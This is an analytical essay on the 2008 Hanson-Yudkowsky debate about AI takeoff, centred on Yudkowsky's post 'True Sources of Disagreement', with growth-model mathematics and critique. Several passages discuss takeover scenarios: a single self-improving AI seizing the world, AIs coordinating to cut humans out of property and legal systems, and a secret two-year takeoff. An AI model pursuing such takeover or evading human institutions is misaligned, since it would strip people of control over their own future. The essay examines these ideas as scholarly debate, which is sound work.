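# Yudkowsky's "True Sources of Disagreement": Why He and Robin Hanson Disagreed about AI Takeoff

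## The 2008 debate and Hanson's position

"True Sources of Disagreement" is a blog post that Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American writer and artificial intelligence researcher, published on 8 December 2008. In it he tries to work out why, after almost four weeks of public argument, he and the economist Robin Hanson still disagreed about how advanced AI would arrive. Hanson teaches at George Mason University in Virginia. Yudkowsky worked for the Singularity Institute, a small nonprofit now called the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. Both men wrote for Overcoming Bias, a group blog about mistakes in reasoning and how to correct them.

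Yudkowsky and Hanson debated AI takeoff, the period in which AI goes from roughly human ability to far beyond it, whether quickly or slowly. Yudkowsky thought takeoff could well be a "foom", a fast, local rise in one AI's abilities that leaves everyone else far behind. Recursive self-improvement would drive this rise, with the AI's gains in ability raising the rate at which it makes further gains. Hanson thought this very unlikely. He expected the first human-level machines to be whole-brain emulations, or "ems", which are particular human brains scanned and run as software. He also expected many owners to share in the results.

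*The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) collects the posts as a book. Near the start, Hanson writes that the two agree that machine intelligence will probably come within a century, that its impact and risk have almost no precedent, and that some people should already be thinking about how to make it friendly. Their big disagreement, he says, is over the chance that a single hand-coded AI will go suddenly and without warning from nearly powerless to overwhelmingly powerful. Hanson put that chance below 1% and took Yudkowsky to put it above 10%.

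Hanson opened the exchange on 12 November 2008. By 7 December he was complaining that it had taken more time than he had planned, and he posted a summary titled "Wrapping Up". Yudkowsky replied the next day with "True Sources of Disagreement", which is the forty-seventh of the fifty-five chapters before the book's postscript. The two continued debating for a few more days without settling anything.

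### Jumps in growth

Hanson approached the question through the history of economic growth. He had set out the argument in June 2008 in *Economics Of The Singularity*, an article for the engineering magazine IEEE Spectrum. He estimated that for roughly two million years, the human population doubled about every 250,000 years. After farming began some 10,000 years ago, the number of farmers doubled about every 900 years, around 250 times as fast. After industry arrived, world output came to double about every 15 years, 60 times as fast again. Growth held fairly steady between these jumps, and even inventions as important as writing or the computer did not change the basic rate.

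Hanson estimated that if a third jump resembled the last two, the world economy would soon double every week to every month. Dividing 15 years by 60 and by 250 gives three months and three weeks, so his forecast is faster than his own figures imply, though this doesn't affect his disagreement with Yudkowsky. Two jumps are a tiny sample. Hanson suggested a couple of earlier ones, such as the arrival of animal brains, but called them speculative. When Yudkowsky asked how surprised he would be if the series ended, Hanson gave that a probability of between a quarter and a half.

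Hanson's candidate for the cause of such a jump was the em, a cheap substitute for human labour. Improving one part of an economy brings smaller and smaller gains to the whole, so a better factory or power plant wouldn't be enough. But wages make up about two-thirds of income in rich countries, so a cheap substitute for workers would affect the whole economy. To make an em, engineers would scan a brain finely enough to record each part of each neuron, model how each part turns inputs into outputs, and run the result on a computer. They wouldn't need to understand how the mind works. A firm could then copy a trained worker in far less time than it takes to raise and school a child. The cost of workers would fall as fast as the cost of computing, which has long dropped faster than the economy has grown. A faster-growing economy would also spend more on better computers, which would speed up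 growth further. All this could happen even if ems were no cleverer than the people scanned.

So Hanson accepted that change could be explosive, but he doubted that one party would capture most of the gains. In *Outside View of Singularity*, a blog post from the same month, he argued that early adopters have gained less from each successive jump. When two lineages cannot share information, the better one can spread only by displacing the other, but farmers and industrialists could copy each other. Interdependence also reduces a leader's advantage. Britain started the Industrial Revolution but gained little on the rest of Western Europe, while Western Europe as a whole pulled well ahead of outsiders. Hanson also suggested, more tentatively, that early adopters gain less because fewer generations now pass in each doubling, which gives them less time to outbreed their rivals.

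He applied this to ems on 22 November, in "Emulations Go Foom". He expected dozens of groups to try once a project with a 1% chance of success cost less than a billion dollars. One of them would eventually produce a sane, cooperative emulation, but he found it hard to see how that group could be much more than a year ahead. Its first ems would probably cost too much to sell, and making them cheaper would mostly take many small improvements, along with suppliers, distributors and regulatory approval. News of each advance would leak. The winner might make trillions of dollars and still be unable to take over the world.

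Carl Shulman, who also contributed guest posts to the debate, objected to this in the comments. He argued that a project could scan a few able people who share an ideology and copy them a million times. The resulting workforce would have a single set of aims, and could keep secrets and hold together better than any human cartel. Hanson answered that profit-seeking firms would choose whom to scan based on sanity and earning power, and that even twins fight. Neither man had an actual case of copied workers to cite. But Shulman's objection is serious, because it describes how one project could gain a runaway lead without a brilliant discovery about minds.

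### Engelbart's team, and whose abstractions to trust

Hanson's other main evidence was historical. He asked readers to imagine UberTool, a company that uses its tools to improve those same tools and keeps the gains to itself until it can suddenly enter and dominate most industries. He then asked what it would take to believe in such a plan. The nearest real case he knew was Douglas Engelbart, best known for the mouse. In 1962 Engelbart proposed using computers to build tools that would help his team build better tools. In 1968 he showed a thousand computer professionals a working system with a mouse, hypertext and video conferencing. He had recognized the computer as the most powerful invention of his century, he had the right tools in mind, and he had a skilled team.

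The team came nowhere near displacing anyone. It lost most of its funding in the early 1970s and dispersed. Hanson doubted that traveling forward in time to see modern software would have helped the team much. He wrote in "Friendly Teams" that most tools need thousands of small insights in addition to a few key ones, and that the small ones usually build up across a large community of people who make and use the tools.

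Yudkowsky found the comparison with Engelbart flabbergasting. He thought the most important factor was how quickly a competitor's output feeds back into the competitor itself, and Engelbart's loop was weak because a better text editor doesn't change the programmer's brain. The example does count against the idea that a small team with excellent tools could pull far ahead. How much it counts against a program that can rewrite itself depends on whether such a program also needs those thousands of small insights, and the two men had no shared evidence on that question.

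The example reflects a disagreement about method. In "Abstraction, Not Analogy", Hanson argues that no feature is deep or superficial in itself, and that a simplification should be judged by whether it suits its purpose. A hammer's length and conductivity matter when explaining why nobody should hold it up in a lightning storm, while its texture and colour matter when judging it as wall art. For a system whose growth suddenly speeds up, Hanson trusted the abstractions of growth economics, which he called "vetted" because thousands of researchers had spent decades trying them on other cases. He said that Yudkowsky had worked out his abstractions himself and that they had no comparable history of use.

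Yudkowsky questioned where the abstractions came from. He said that grouping human brains, farming, industry and self-improving AI under one heading nearly settles the argument in advance. He had a similar worry about trends. Moore's Law, loosely the steady doubling of the computing power a dollar buys, comes from the work of human engineers who think at human speed. He argued that nobody should expect the old doubling time to hold once minds a million times faster do the engineering.

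### "Wrapping Up"

When Hanson summed up the debate, he restated the scenario he disputed, in which a single AI grows within a few weeks, largely by internal means, from weak and unnoticed to strong enough to take over the world. He thought the growth rate was far too high and found the mathematics behind it unpersuasive. But he said his main disagreement was about locality, the degree to which gains stay inside one project instead of spreading through the economy.

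To explain it, Hanson divides a system into "architecture", its most important and least modular features, and "content", its many small modular ones. In a chess program, the search method would be architecture and a library of stored openings would be content. In his scenario, a large community of AI developers with paying customers mostly follows common standards and shares content. Their AIs improve mainly by accumulating more content, at a rate that depends on how much they already have, and architecture matters little. The AI sector as a whole might then grow very quickly, but it is hard to see how one project could get far ahead, because whatever helps it soon helps its rivals too.

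Hanson had argued the day before, in "Shared AI Wins", that technologies tend to arrive in a great variety of designs and then converge on a standard, leaving behind the loners who start from scratch. Yudkowsky expected the reverse for AI. He thought two AIs of different design would store what they learned about the same apple in effectively different languages, so it would be easier for each to learn afresh than to import the other's knowledge.

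If content is so easily shared, a foom has to come from architecture. Hanson asks how many architectural insights there are, and how fast anyone could find them. If a project found twenty deep ones in a row, each would make the system twice as effective, and each doubling would be just enough to reach the next insight. The total gain would be 2^20, or about a millionfold, which Hanson writes would be "nowhere near enough".

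Hanson explained three days later why a millionfold gain would not be enough. He was measuring total capacity to get things done, something like economic output. There are close to ten billion people, so an AI that can take over the world must have some ten orders of magnitude (factors of ten) more capacity than one person, and it presumably starts with far less than one person has. He guessed that it would have to grow by more than twenty orders of magnitude, "or sixty doublings". (Strictly, twenty orders of magnitude take about sixty-six.) A project would therefore need more than three times as many insights as in his example, each as strong as those.

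Yudkowsky replied that it might take some years to bring an AI to a critical point. From there he counted two to six orders of magnitude of growth to nanotechnology (manufacturing at the scale of molecules), and the remaining growth would follow from that. A million is six orders of magnitude, so the same twenty insights that fall far short on Hanson's count would reach the top of Yudkowsky's range. A good part of the dispute over what is "enough" therefore depends on where each man starts and stops counting.

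The remaining question is whether such a run of insights exists. In nine years as a computer researcher, Hanson had seen a few architectural concepts recombined over and over, in systems that had too little content. He asked what evidence there was for anything better, in AI or in the evolution of brains. That is a fair demand, but his own evidence is one person's impression of a field that had not yet produced what they were arguing about.

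Yudkowsky also pointed to a gap in the locality argument. Even if no AI outruns the other AIs, all of them together might outrun humanity and find it easy to cut slow and defenceless humans out of the system. Hanson doubted it would be easy, since the AIs would depend on property rights and similar institutions to keep the peace among themselves and would not want to put those institutions at risk.

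### The search for a true rejection

Hanson ended "Wrapping Up" by asking what Yudkowsky knew that the rest of the world didn't, and why, if he had such revolutionary clues, he couldn't just tell people. Yudkowsky had published part of an answer the day before, in "Is That Your True Rejection?". By a true rejection he means whatever actually caused someone to reject a claim, as opposed to the reason they give when asked. Some people had dismissed his views on AI, saying he had no PhD. He doubted that this was their true rejection, since nobody raised it when he wrote about human rationality. He also cites Eric Drexler, who spent six years writing up the technical case for molecular nanotechnology and got a doctorate for it. As far as Yudkowsky had heard, the people who had demanded this did not change their minds.

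He then extends the idea to disagreements between careful people, which he and Hanson both saw as a sign that something had gone wrong. In 1976 the mathematician Robert Aumann proved that two ideal reasoners who would believe the same things given the same information cannot knowingly hold different opinions, because each must treat the other's opinion as evidence. In *Are Disagreements Honest?* (2004), Cowen and Hanson argue that the result holds under much weaker assumptions, and that real people keep disagreeing mostly because each privately believes he reasons better than others.

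Yudkowsky argued that if both sides could easily state their real reasons, they would have settled the dispute at their first meeting, so a lasting disagreement probably rests on something hard to convey or hard to expose. His candidates include uncommon technical knowledge, intuitions that are hard to put into words, and habits of thought acquired from a profession, possibly for good reason. They also include more embarrassing ones, such as fear of having been wrong and self-deception to protect one's pride. He proposed that people may openly ask whether an opponent's stated reason is the true one, or whether it comes from some intuition or professional outlook. They should leave the embarrassing possibilities for the opponent to consider privately, because public psychoanalysis tends to wreck a conversation.

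Hanson commented that there need not be one true objection, because many factors can add up to an estimate. Two days later, Yudkowsky nevertheless looked for one behind Hanson's position, and settled on economists' professional habit of modelling minds as sealed, human-like units.

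## Yudkowsky's diagnosis and Hanson's replies

Yudkowsky opens the post by admitting that finding the source of a disagreement is hard, because it requires knowing why both sides believe what they do, and each man can examine only his own mind. He had worn himself out the day before asking how much of AI comes down to large insights, how much is unavoidable detail, and why he believed what he did about it. That is very nearly the main question Hanson had put to him in "Wrapping Up", but he doesn't report an answer, and his guess about Hanson leaves the question open. When Hanson later quoted the passages that follow as though they were the answer, Yudkowsky replied that they were unrelated and that he had only mentioned what he was doing that day.

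### Minds as black boxes

Yudkowsky is bothered most by the kind of agent Hanson puts in his models. He describes these agents as "little black boxes assumed to be similar to humans", except that there are more of them and they cost less to build, teach and run. In these models, nobody enlarges, redesigns or even speeds up the boxes. To Yudkowsky, Hanson's future therefore looks like the present with cheaper labour and an economy that doubles every month instead of every sixteen years. Yudkowsky admits that he has the opposite habit of rarely thinking about more than one box at a time.

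Hanson corrected parts of Yudkowsky's account in the comments. He had guessed a doubling time of a week to a month. Yudkowsky had at first written six months, a figure from an older Hanson paper. Hanson had also explicitly discussed communities of faster ems, and he had tried to make computing improve with practice in his growth model, though Yudkowsky described the model's computing progress as fixed from outside.

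Yudkowsky's charge is too sweeping as he worded it, but it has some merit. Four days earlier, Hanson had said that the simplest economic models should contain a single quantity of labour, which combines the number of workers, their hours, how fast they think and how well they are trained. Such a model has no obvious way to distinguish one worker who thinks twice as fast from two ordinary workers, a difference Yudkowsky thinks is enormous.

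### Four ways to add thinking

Yudkowsky argues that population, time, brain size and mind design each follow a different scaling law. Ten thousand researchers working for one year put in as many researcher-years as a hundred researchers working for a century, but they can't do the same work. In the earlier exchange, he had argued that science moves in cycles, in which people pick the best ideas of one generation and build on them. More time allows more cycles, while more people only raise the quality of the best idea in each cycle. If the quality of ideas followed a bell curve, going from a hundred researchers to ten thousand would typically raise the best idea only from about 2.5 standard deviations above the average to about 3.9.

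If the researchers themselves run on computer chips, and new chips arrive that are a hundred times as fast, the owners can run the same researchers a hundred times as fast, run a hundred times as many at the old speed, or do some of both. They will pick whatever brings the most progress, so the gain must be at least as large as the gain from speeding up time a hundredfold. Hanson granted that a model could reasonably treat the speed of research workers separately. But he pointed out that real laboratories, such as Intel's, accept somewhat slower workers in exchange for lower salaries or more experience, and that a model in which only speed matters leaves out a great deal. Yudkowsky's argument also works only if the researchers' experiments speed up along with their thoughts.

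Yudkowsky's example for brain size and design is the chimpanzee. Its brain has about a quarter of the volume of a human's, yet four chimpanzees do not equal one human. Chimpanzees share 95% of human DNA but cannot understand 95% of what humans can. This shows that a fairly small change in a brain can achieve what no number of the old brains could, but it's much weaker evidence about the next change. Size and design changed together between the two species, so one comparison can't measure the effect of either. People also learn much of what they can do from other people, and chimpanzees have no such inheritance. Hanson thought that a fourfold difference in brain size was far from enough to show that evolution had not run into diminishing returns.

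### The brain as a first draft

Yudkowsky expects large gains from redesigning intelligence because he thinks the human brain is poorly designed. He calls it "a haphazard thing, thrown together by idiot evolution", a thin layer of icing on a chimpanzee cake. He argues that if a smaller change to a chimpanzee had been enough to start a technological civilization, people would be having this conversation at that lower level of intelligence. Humans should therefore be near the minimum intelligence needed to build such a civilization. This reasoning is somewhat loose, since people had brains of modern size for a very long time before anyone farmed, so something besides brains must have been holding them back.

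Yudkowsky thinks the brain's hardware is no better. Neurons run at less than a millionth of the speed of transistors and send signals at less than a millionth of the speed of light. Each operation at a synapse, the junction between two neurons, gives off about a million times as much heat as thermodynamics requires for a one-bit operation at room temperature. Yudkowsky concludes that it should be physically possible to run a brain a million times as fast without shrinking or cooling it. The heat figure matters because a brain running that fast would overheat if each operation gave off as much heat as it does now. But these are comparisons with what physics permits, and they don't show how close engineers can get. They also overstate the transistor's advantage, since a neuron typically combines thousands of inputs when it fires, and the brain's connections all work in parallel.

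Yudkowsky sees no reason to think the brain's software is any closer to its limits. Evolution built the retina backward, with the wiring in front of the cells that detect light, and people make systematic errors on even simple problems. He thinks most of these flaws come from a stupid design process and are not inherent to intelligence.

Yudkowsky illustrates how strange the human position is with a parable about the first replicator, the first pattern in nature that made copies of itself. It had to be something that could arise by accident, but the second replicator didn't, because it could arise from copies of the first. Similarly, evolution produced the human mind without another mind designing it, and Yudkowsky expects the minds that humans design to differ from it as much as later life differed from the first replicator. He says the world "shattered" with the first replicator and again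 with human intelligence, and he can't believe it won't shatter a third time.

Hanson answered on 10 December in "What Core Argument?". He compared himself to the woman in a Monty Python sketch who gives up her liver after hearing how vast the universe is. He agreed that a stupid designer probably left substantial improvements to be found. But he said we can't infer from this how much architecture contributes to a mind compared with content, or how easily anyone could quickly find many powerful improvements. He also asked why the origins of life and of human minds are the right comparisons for AI.

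In the comments, Yudkowsky explained that he thought mind design did have diminishing returns, but that they would not set in at the human level, because nothing is special about that level and human minds have many visible flaws. Hanson didn't see how that conclusion followed. Yudkowsky replied that correcting the flaws would already take a mind past human ability. He thought scientists spend so much of their mental effort on red herrings, silly ideas and trips to the bathroom that the cognitive part of their work could be sped up at least a thousandfold. Hanson answered that he could tell when a car's bumper was too heavy without having any idea how to make a car.

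I find no derivation of the factor of a thousand in the exchange.

 

Taken literally, the claim means that a scientist who works two thousand hours a year spends about two of them on key insights. Even if that is right, the scientist spends much of the remaining time finding out which ideas are misleading, and a better mind would still have to do some of that searching. Hanson has the stronger case here, because the visible flaws in human minds are good evidence that better minds are possible but little help in estimating how long it takes to build one.

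Hanson did not think opening the box was wrong in itself. Muehlhauser (2016), in *Hanson on intelligence explosion, from Age of Em*, quotes Hanson's later account of a scenario in which a small team with tiny resources finds a big innovation in AI software architecture and applies it to its system. Hanson found this scenario implausible, even though it involves redesigning a mind.

### How much is a week?

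In "Wrapping Up", Hanson italicized the claim that an AI could take over the world "within a few weeks". Yudkowsky replies that a week sounds short only to a human. It contains about 10^49 Planck times, which are roughly the shortest intervals that present physics can describe. More usefully, a 2 GHz processor, which runs two billion cycles a second, can carry out 10^15 sequential operations in a week. The arithmetic is right, since 604,800 seconds at two billion cycles a second comes to about 1.2 × 10^15.

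If neurons fire at most about 200 times a second, a forty-year human career allows about 2.5 × 10^11 firings in sequence. The processor completes nearly five thousand times as many steps in its week. But this count doesn't show how many steps the job needs, which Yudkowsky never estimates. A computer may also need a vast number of operations to reproduce one neural step across a whole brain.

Experiments may also slow research down, however fast the researchers think. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) treats AI research as the product of two inputs, cognitive labour and computing power for research. Sceptics of an intelligence explosion think that each input is of limited use without more of the other, because researchers have to test their ideas in experiments that need a lot of computing power. If they are right, a very fast thinker would spend much of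 its time waiting for results.

The next day, in "Disjunctions, Antipredictions, Etc.", Yudkowsky tried to turn the count into an argument about probability. A century at 2 GHz comes to about 6 × 10^18 operations, which he rounds to 10^19. He argues that any AI that fooms will probably need either fewer than 10^15 operations, about a week's worth, or more than 10^19, because the range between them is so narrow. On a logarithmic scale from the Planck time to the age of the universe, which spans about 61 orders of magnitude, the range from a week to a century takes up less than four, or 6%.

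But a processor can't do anything in less than one clock cycle, and if the scale starts there, the share rises to about 14%. If the scale runs from one second to a thousand years, the share is more than a third. The conclusion depends on which durations count as candidates, and Yudkowsky himself called this a "pretty naive version" of the story.

On 11 December, in "What I Think, If Not Why", Yudkowsky no longer required a foom to happen within a week. He wrote that one taking two years, or about 10^17 serial operations, would "still carry the weight of the argument". Hanson commented that if the AI became visible after one year, the world might have a year to destroy it. Yudkowsky answered that keeping a project secure for two years may be difficult but is hardly unheard of.

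This concession is bigger than it looks. The philosopher Nick Bostrom later sorted takeoffs by speed, and *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) gives his ranges as minutes to days for a fast takeoff and months to years for a moderate one, so a two-year takeoff is moderate. Hanson had said in November that the key issues came from a timescale much shorter than one team's lead over another, or than the time others need to react. Over two years, rivals have time to copy and governments to notice, so the argument has to rest far more on secrecy and on gains staying inside the project.

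### Who vets the abstractions?

Yudkowsky accepts that untested concepts often fail, but he rejects this as a reason to keep the boxes shut. His argument is about what happens when someone redesigns minds, which nobody has ever observed, so a rule against anything "unvetted" would leave him with nothing to say. He also doubts that Hanson applies the rule evenly. He compares his own simple model of researchers running on their own chips with Hanson's model of growth with machine workers, and asks which one past experience constrains more. Both go beyond anything economists have observed. He asks "in all humility" whether the lack of vetting is Hanson's true reason for rejecting his argument, or whether Hanson dislikes the conclusions for other reasons, which may well be good ones.

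Yudkowsky had already argued, in "Underconstrained Abstractions", that fitting the data is a weaker test of a theory than it sounds. His example was economic theories in which people make new ideas by combining old ones. A hundred ideas taken three at a time give 161,700 combinations, so such a theory soon implies more ideas than anyone could explore. But any other theory that implies a surplus of ideas fits the same history equally well, so the data don't support the claim about combinations in particular. Hanson asked whether this was supposed to make the whole field useless or Yudkowsky's abstractions just as good. His own rule was to test concepts on nearby cases and then apply them to distant ones.

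In the comments on "True Sources of Disagreement", Hanson said that most readers of the blog couldn't judge which model was better vetted, and that specialists in growth economics were in the best position to do so. He added that he had given detailed objections too. Yudkowsky had no quarrel with the detailed objections, but he wouldn't necessarily trust the specialists, because their profession had never required them to deal with nonhumans. He suggested asking the economist James Miller. Hanson proposed his colleague Garrett Jones, who studied intelligence and growth. Yudkowsky checked that Hanson and Jones had not discussed the issue, then agreed to a reply by email.

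An expert could have told them whether Yudkowsky's model left out something that growth economists have learned to include, but it is harder to see how an expert could have settled the main point. Every economy on record has had researchers who think at human speed, so we can't learn from the record what happens when that changes. Hanson's rule is a sensible defence against invented mechanisms, but it doesn't help when all the nearby cases share the feature in dispute.

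*Are AIs Homo Economicus?* (2008), posted the day after Yudkowsky's post, was Hanson's fullest reply to the charge about black boxes. He found the complaint odd, because people usually accuse economists of putting too little humanity in their models. Just as physicists assume frictionless surfaces, economists assume people who are identical, live forever, know everything and make no mistakes. To a first approximation, he wrote, economists can't tell whether the agents in their models are AIs or humans. He argued that every usable model leaves out almost everything, so we have to ask which omissions would mislead most. He suggested modeling AIs as agents that could copy themselves, save backups and run at different speeds, and that might buy and sell parts of minds.

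Yudkowsky answered that Hanson still left out AIs that expand their own brains and rewrite their own software. Yudkowsky expected much steeper gains from these changes than from speed or numbers. Hanson replied that the trade in mind parts already covered this. Economists assume that any product can be improved, he said, and the question of how easily mind parts can be improved, and how much this would raise a mind's productivity, "is exactly the debate we've been having".

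Hanson's reply answers the claim that economics cannot accommodate redesigned minds, but it treats improvements as goods that one mind can sell to another. If an AI's improvements only work inside that AI, as Yudkowsky expected, there is no market for them. Hanson therefore assumes much of what the two disputed about locality.

### War, property and Cyc

Toward the end of the post, Yudkowsky lists other likely sources of disagreement, including Hanson's language. Hanson had described building a "Friendly AI", one designed so that its values remain good for humanity, as "total war", and the finished AI as "a God to rule us all". Yudkowsky thought Hanson must be picturing a very different outcome from his own, and that this caused some of the emotion in the dispute.

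The phrase came from "Total Tech Wars", posted on 29 November. Hanson argued that people can turn almost any new technology into a war by expecting others to treat it as one. Yudkowsky replied that this holds only in some technological landscapes. Where progress is smooth, nobody can take everything. Where it is fairly steep, one party can pull ahead if the others don't share, and expecting conflict can cause it. Where there are cliffs, one more discovery gives somebody the option of taking over the world, even if everyone has shared until then. He put AI in the landscape with cliffs, and insisted that having the option is different from using it to hurt people. Hanson wanted a very good argument that AI was so unlike every earlier technology. He also warned that if AIs can't easily take over, projects that announce such a plan could needlessly provoke serious conflict.

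They also returned to the question of whether AIs would cut humans out of the legal system. In *Are AIs Homo Economicus?*, Hanson argued that genuinely selfish creatures could run a global economy with only somewhat more policing. Yudkowsky said he had been talking about selfish humans, who can't watch everyone at once. He thought AIs would have no trouble acting together, because they could monitor all their investments and read their advisers' source code. One of Hanson's readers thought that relying on property rights to protect humans in the long run "seems like science fiction", because entities with unknown motives would be able to do so much.

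Hanson thought future creatures would refuse to enforce a system that gave most income to a few "ancients", but would probably enforce limited rights, such as rights to land or sunlight, to keep the peace. He argued that even a tiny share of such vast wealth would be plenty to live on. Yudkowsky asked him to explain step by step how a poor majority of AIs would throw out the more generous system, and what they would be thinking as they did. Hanson said he would consider writing a post about it. Yudkowsky's question is a good one because Hanson already allows that AIs can drop a legal right when it costs them too much, which means human safety depends on human rights costing AIs little.

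The last item is Cyc, a project Hanson admired, in which Douglas Lenat and his colleagues entered commonsense knowledge into a computer by hand. Lenat had earlier built Eurisko, a program that revised its own methods, and had concluded from it that AIs learn slowly mainly because they have so little knowledge. If he was right, that supports Hanson's view that content matters more than architecture. Yudkowsky thought that Cyc had almost no knowledge. He proposed replacing all its English words with random symbols and seeing what it could still do. He expected that the chess computer Deep Blue would play as well as before under the same test, while Cyc would be left with a little logic and arithmetic. Hanson objected that scrambling every word a person spoke or heard would also destroy that person's ability to converse.

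### "Two Visions of Heritage"

Hanson accepted the invitation to look deeper, and on 9 December he redescribed the dispute as one about what the future inherits. In his own view, the future inherits a huge stock of innovations in cells, minds, farming and industry, most of them modular content that competition has slowly accumulated. In the view he attributed to Yudkowsky, a small team of geniuses sees far into the nature of mind and love and builds an AI that reinvents everything else from raw data. The AI then rules forever, and the universe becomes wonderful or horrible depending on how wise the team was. Hanson called his own version a dry account of impersonal forces and the other a "grand inspiring saga" about a few mythic heroes.

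Yudkowsky said this did not represent his views "even poorly". Two days later he published "What I Think, If Not Why", which lists his positions and deliberately leaves out the justification. His strongest objection was that the builders of a Friendly AI were not supposed to give it their own ideals, whether libertarianism, socialism or making people happy. They would have it work out what humanity as a whole would want after full reflection, and act on whatever had the most coherent support. He also said that a well-designed mind would need some data, though much less than a human, and that it would learn from programmers and later from a large pool of electronic data.

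So Hanson got an important part wrong, but not everything. The same list includes the claims that intelligence is mostly about architecture and that architecture is mostly about deep insights. These claims are the answer missing from "True Sources of Disagreement", but they come without the argument Hanson had asked for. Hanson also didn't change his mind about values. He said that an AI that follows everyone's considered wishes still follows a plan that somebody chose, and that many people would see the attempt to put it in charge as an act of war.

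Yudkowsky pressed Hanson on 15 December to say what he would do with unlimited power. Hanson said he would think very carefully and take advice. He added that he had no objection to Yudkowsky's plans for such power and approved of his working on them, though he thought the chance of ever needing them was rather small. He complained that if enough people overestimated that chance, other important futures would get too little attention.

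## Whether intelligence compounds: the two growth models and later evidence

In "True Sources of Disagreement", Yudkowsky compares his own model, "Moore's Researchers", which he had posted three days earlier, with one from an older paper by Hanson. Both describe an economy where computers do the thinking and growth soon becomes far faster than any on record. The models differ in how strongly the gains from thinking feed back into further thinking.

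### Researchers who run on their own chips

Yudkowsky introduces his model in *Sustained Strong Recursion* (2008) with a man who earns $100,000 a year and spends it all. The man then buys a $10,000 bond that pays $500 a year, and spends the $500 too. His income rises by half a percent and stays there. If he kept reinvesting the interest instead, his wealth would grow exponentially. Yudkowsky calls only the second case a strong recursion.

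He then asks which case describes computer chips. One reader had argued that progress in chips already speeds up further progress, because chip engineers use computers. Yudkowsky tests this by imagining Intel's engineers working only with computers from 1998, ten years out of date, or with sealed machines from 2018. He guesses that neither would matter much, and that chips might double in power every seventeen or nineteen months instead of every eighteen. A commenter objected that nobody could simulate a modern chip on 1998 hardware. Yudkowsky answered that Intel would link many old machines together and pay somewhat more. He admitted that he didn't work at Intel and was guessing.

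The result changes if the engineers run on the chips. Let s be the speed of computers and t be calendar time. Moore's Law then says roughly that s = e^t, in suitable units. But the historical record fits equally well if speed depends on y, the amount of time the researchers have experienced, because human researchers have always experienced one year per year. Yudkowsky now supposes that the engineers, their customers and everyone else are uploads (another word for ems) running on the newest chips. Their experienced time passes at the speed of those chips:

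dy/dt = s = e^y

Rearranging gives e^(-y) dy = dt, and integrating both sides gives y = -ln(C - t), where the constant C depends on the starting point. The speed of the chips is 1/(C - t), which goes to infinity as t approaches C.

With a doubling time of eighteen months, the first doubling takes eighteen calendar months. The researchers now think twice as fast, so their next eighteen months of work take nine calendar months, and the following eighteen take four and a half. If this continues indefinitely, the steps add up to 36 months. This assumes the researchers' speed stays constant between doublings. If the chips improve continuously, the first doubling takes only about 13 months, and their speed goes to infinity after 18/ln 2, or about 26 months.

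Yudkowsky doesn't believe the curve would reach infinity, because physical limits would flatten it. Progress could also stall before then. If chipmakers needed ten years to get past an obstacle, uploads running at 64 times human speed would also experience a ten-year delay, but it would last less than two calendar months. He also assumes that robots give the researchers faster hands and eyes. If physical work is the bottleneck, he says, the equation should use the rate at which sensors and manipulators improve.

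Yudkowsky calls the scenario "not the tiniest bit realistic". It leaves out smarter minds, which he considers the interesting part, and doesn't explain how a whole civilization came to run on chips. He uses it only to show how much a strong feedback loop changes a growth curve. Giving the uploads chips from six doublings ahead would make their civilization progress 64 times as fast in calendar time, while he thought giving similar chips to Intel's human engineers would do very little.

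In the comments, Hanson said that loops of mutually reinforcing factors don't always produce accelerating growth. He also called the model extremely stark and said it left out things that even the simplest standard growth models include. Yudkowsky agreed that a loop can stall. Like the man with one bond, a compiler (a program that translates code for a computer) can make itself run faster once, but the faster version can't improve itself further.

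### Hanson's growth paper

Hanson, in *Economic Growth Given Machine Intelligence*, starts from a standard model of total output, Y:

Y = A · L^α · K^β · M^γ

Here A is the general level of technology, L is labour, M is ordinary computers, and K is all other capital, including factories and education. Each exponent sets how strongly output responds to its input. If β is 0.5, for example, 1% more capital raises output by about 0.5%. Hanson makes the three exponents add up to less than one, so doubling every input less than doubles output.

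He then splits labour into humans, H, and machines that can replace them, U. While computers are expensive, nobody builds machine workers and U is zero. Once computers are cheap enough, investors build as many machine workers as pay for themselves. Labour becomes something the economy can manufacture, at a price that falls as fast as the price of computers. The steady growth rate of output is

g = (a + α·h - γ·p) / (1 - β - γ)

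where a, h and p are the growth rates of technology, human population and computer prices. The last of these is negative. When machines take over all the work, the weight α that belonged to human labour moves to γ.

Hanson sets α at 0.25, β at 0.5 and γ at 0.02. He assumes that technology improves by 1% a year, population grows by 1.5% a year, and computer prices halve every two years, a continuous decline of about 35% a year. Before the change, the numerator is about 0.021 and the denominator is 0.48, so output grows by 4.3% a year and doubles in 16 years. Afterwards, α is zero and γ is 0.27, which makes the numerator about 0.104 and the denominator 0.23, so output grows by 45% a year and doubles in about 18 months. The numerator rises because cheaper computers now mean cheaper workers, and the denominator shrinks because extra output can buy extra workers.

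The result is sensitive to the exponents. When Hanson raises them by a fifth and adjusts technology to keep today's growth rate the same, the new doubling time falls below six months. This case is the source of Yudkowsky's six-month figure, which Hanson corrected.

In this version, computer prices halve every two years no matter how many machine minds work on better chips. Yudkowsky complained that this Moore's Law was "exogenous", meaning that it comes from outside the model. Hanson replied by pointing to learning by doing, which makes Moore's Law endogenous, so that the economy's own activity drives it. Each man was right about a different part of the paper. The 45% figure comes from the exogenous model, which the paper's abstract also describes as exogenous. Learning by doing appears in a short section on variations, and its results are far more dramatic.

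In that variation, general technology improves as a power φ of all past output, and computer prices fall as a power ψ of all past use of computers. The growth rate becomes

g = α·h / (1 - β - φ - γ/(1 - ψ))

Hanson picks φ = 0.23 and ψ = 0.89 because they reproduce the familiar doubling time of 16 years. But with ψ that high, the last term divides γ by 0.11, making it about nine times as large. The denominator starts at only 0.088. Moving 0.009 of labour's weight from humans to machines lowers it by 0.082, and moving 0.01 makes it negative.

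| Weight of human labour (α) | Doubling time if technology improves at a fixed rate | Doubling time if technology improves with experience |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 16 years | 16 years |
| 0.241 | 14 years | 13 months |
| 0.24 | about 14 years | none: growth keeps accelerating |
| 0.05 | 27 months | none: growth keeps accelerating |
| 0 | 18 months | none: growth keeps accelerating |

The paper gives 13 months for the second row, though its rounded parameters give a figure closer to 15. Once machines take over just 4% of what human labour contributes, the model has no steady growth rate. Hanson says it then implies ever-accelerating growth, and he returns to the exogenous version "to remain conservative".

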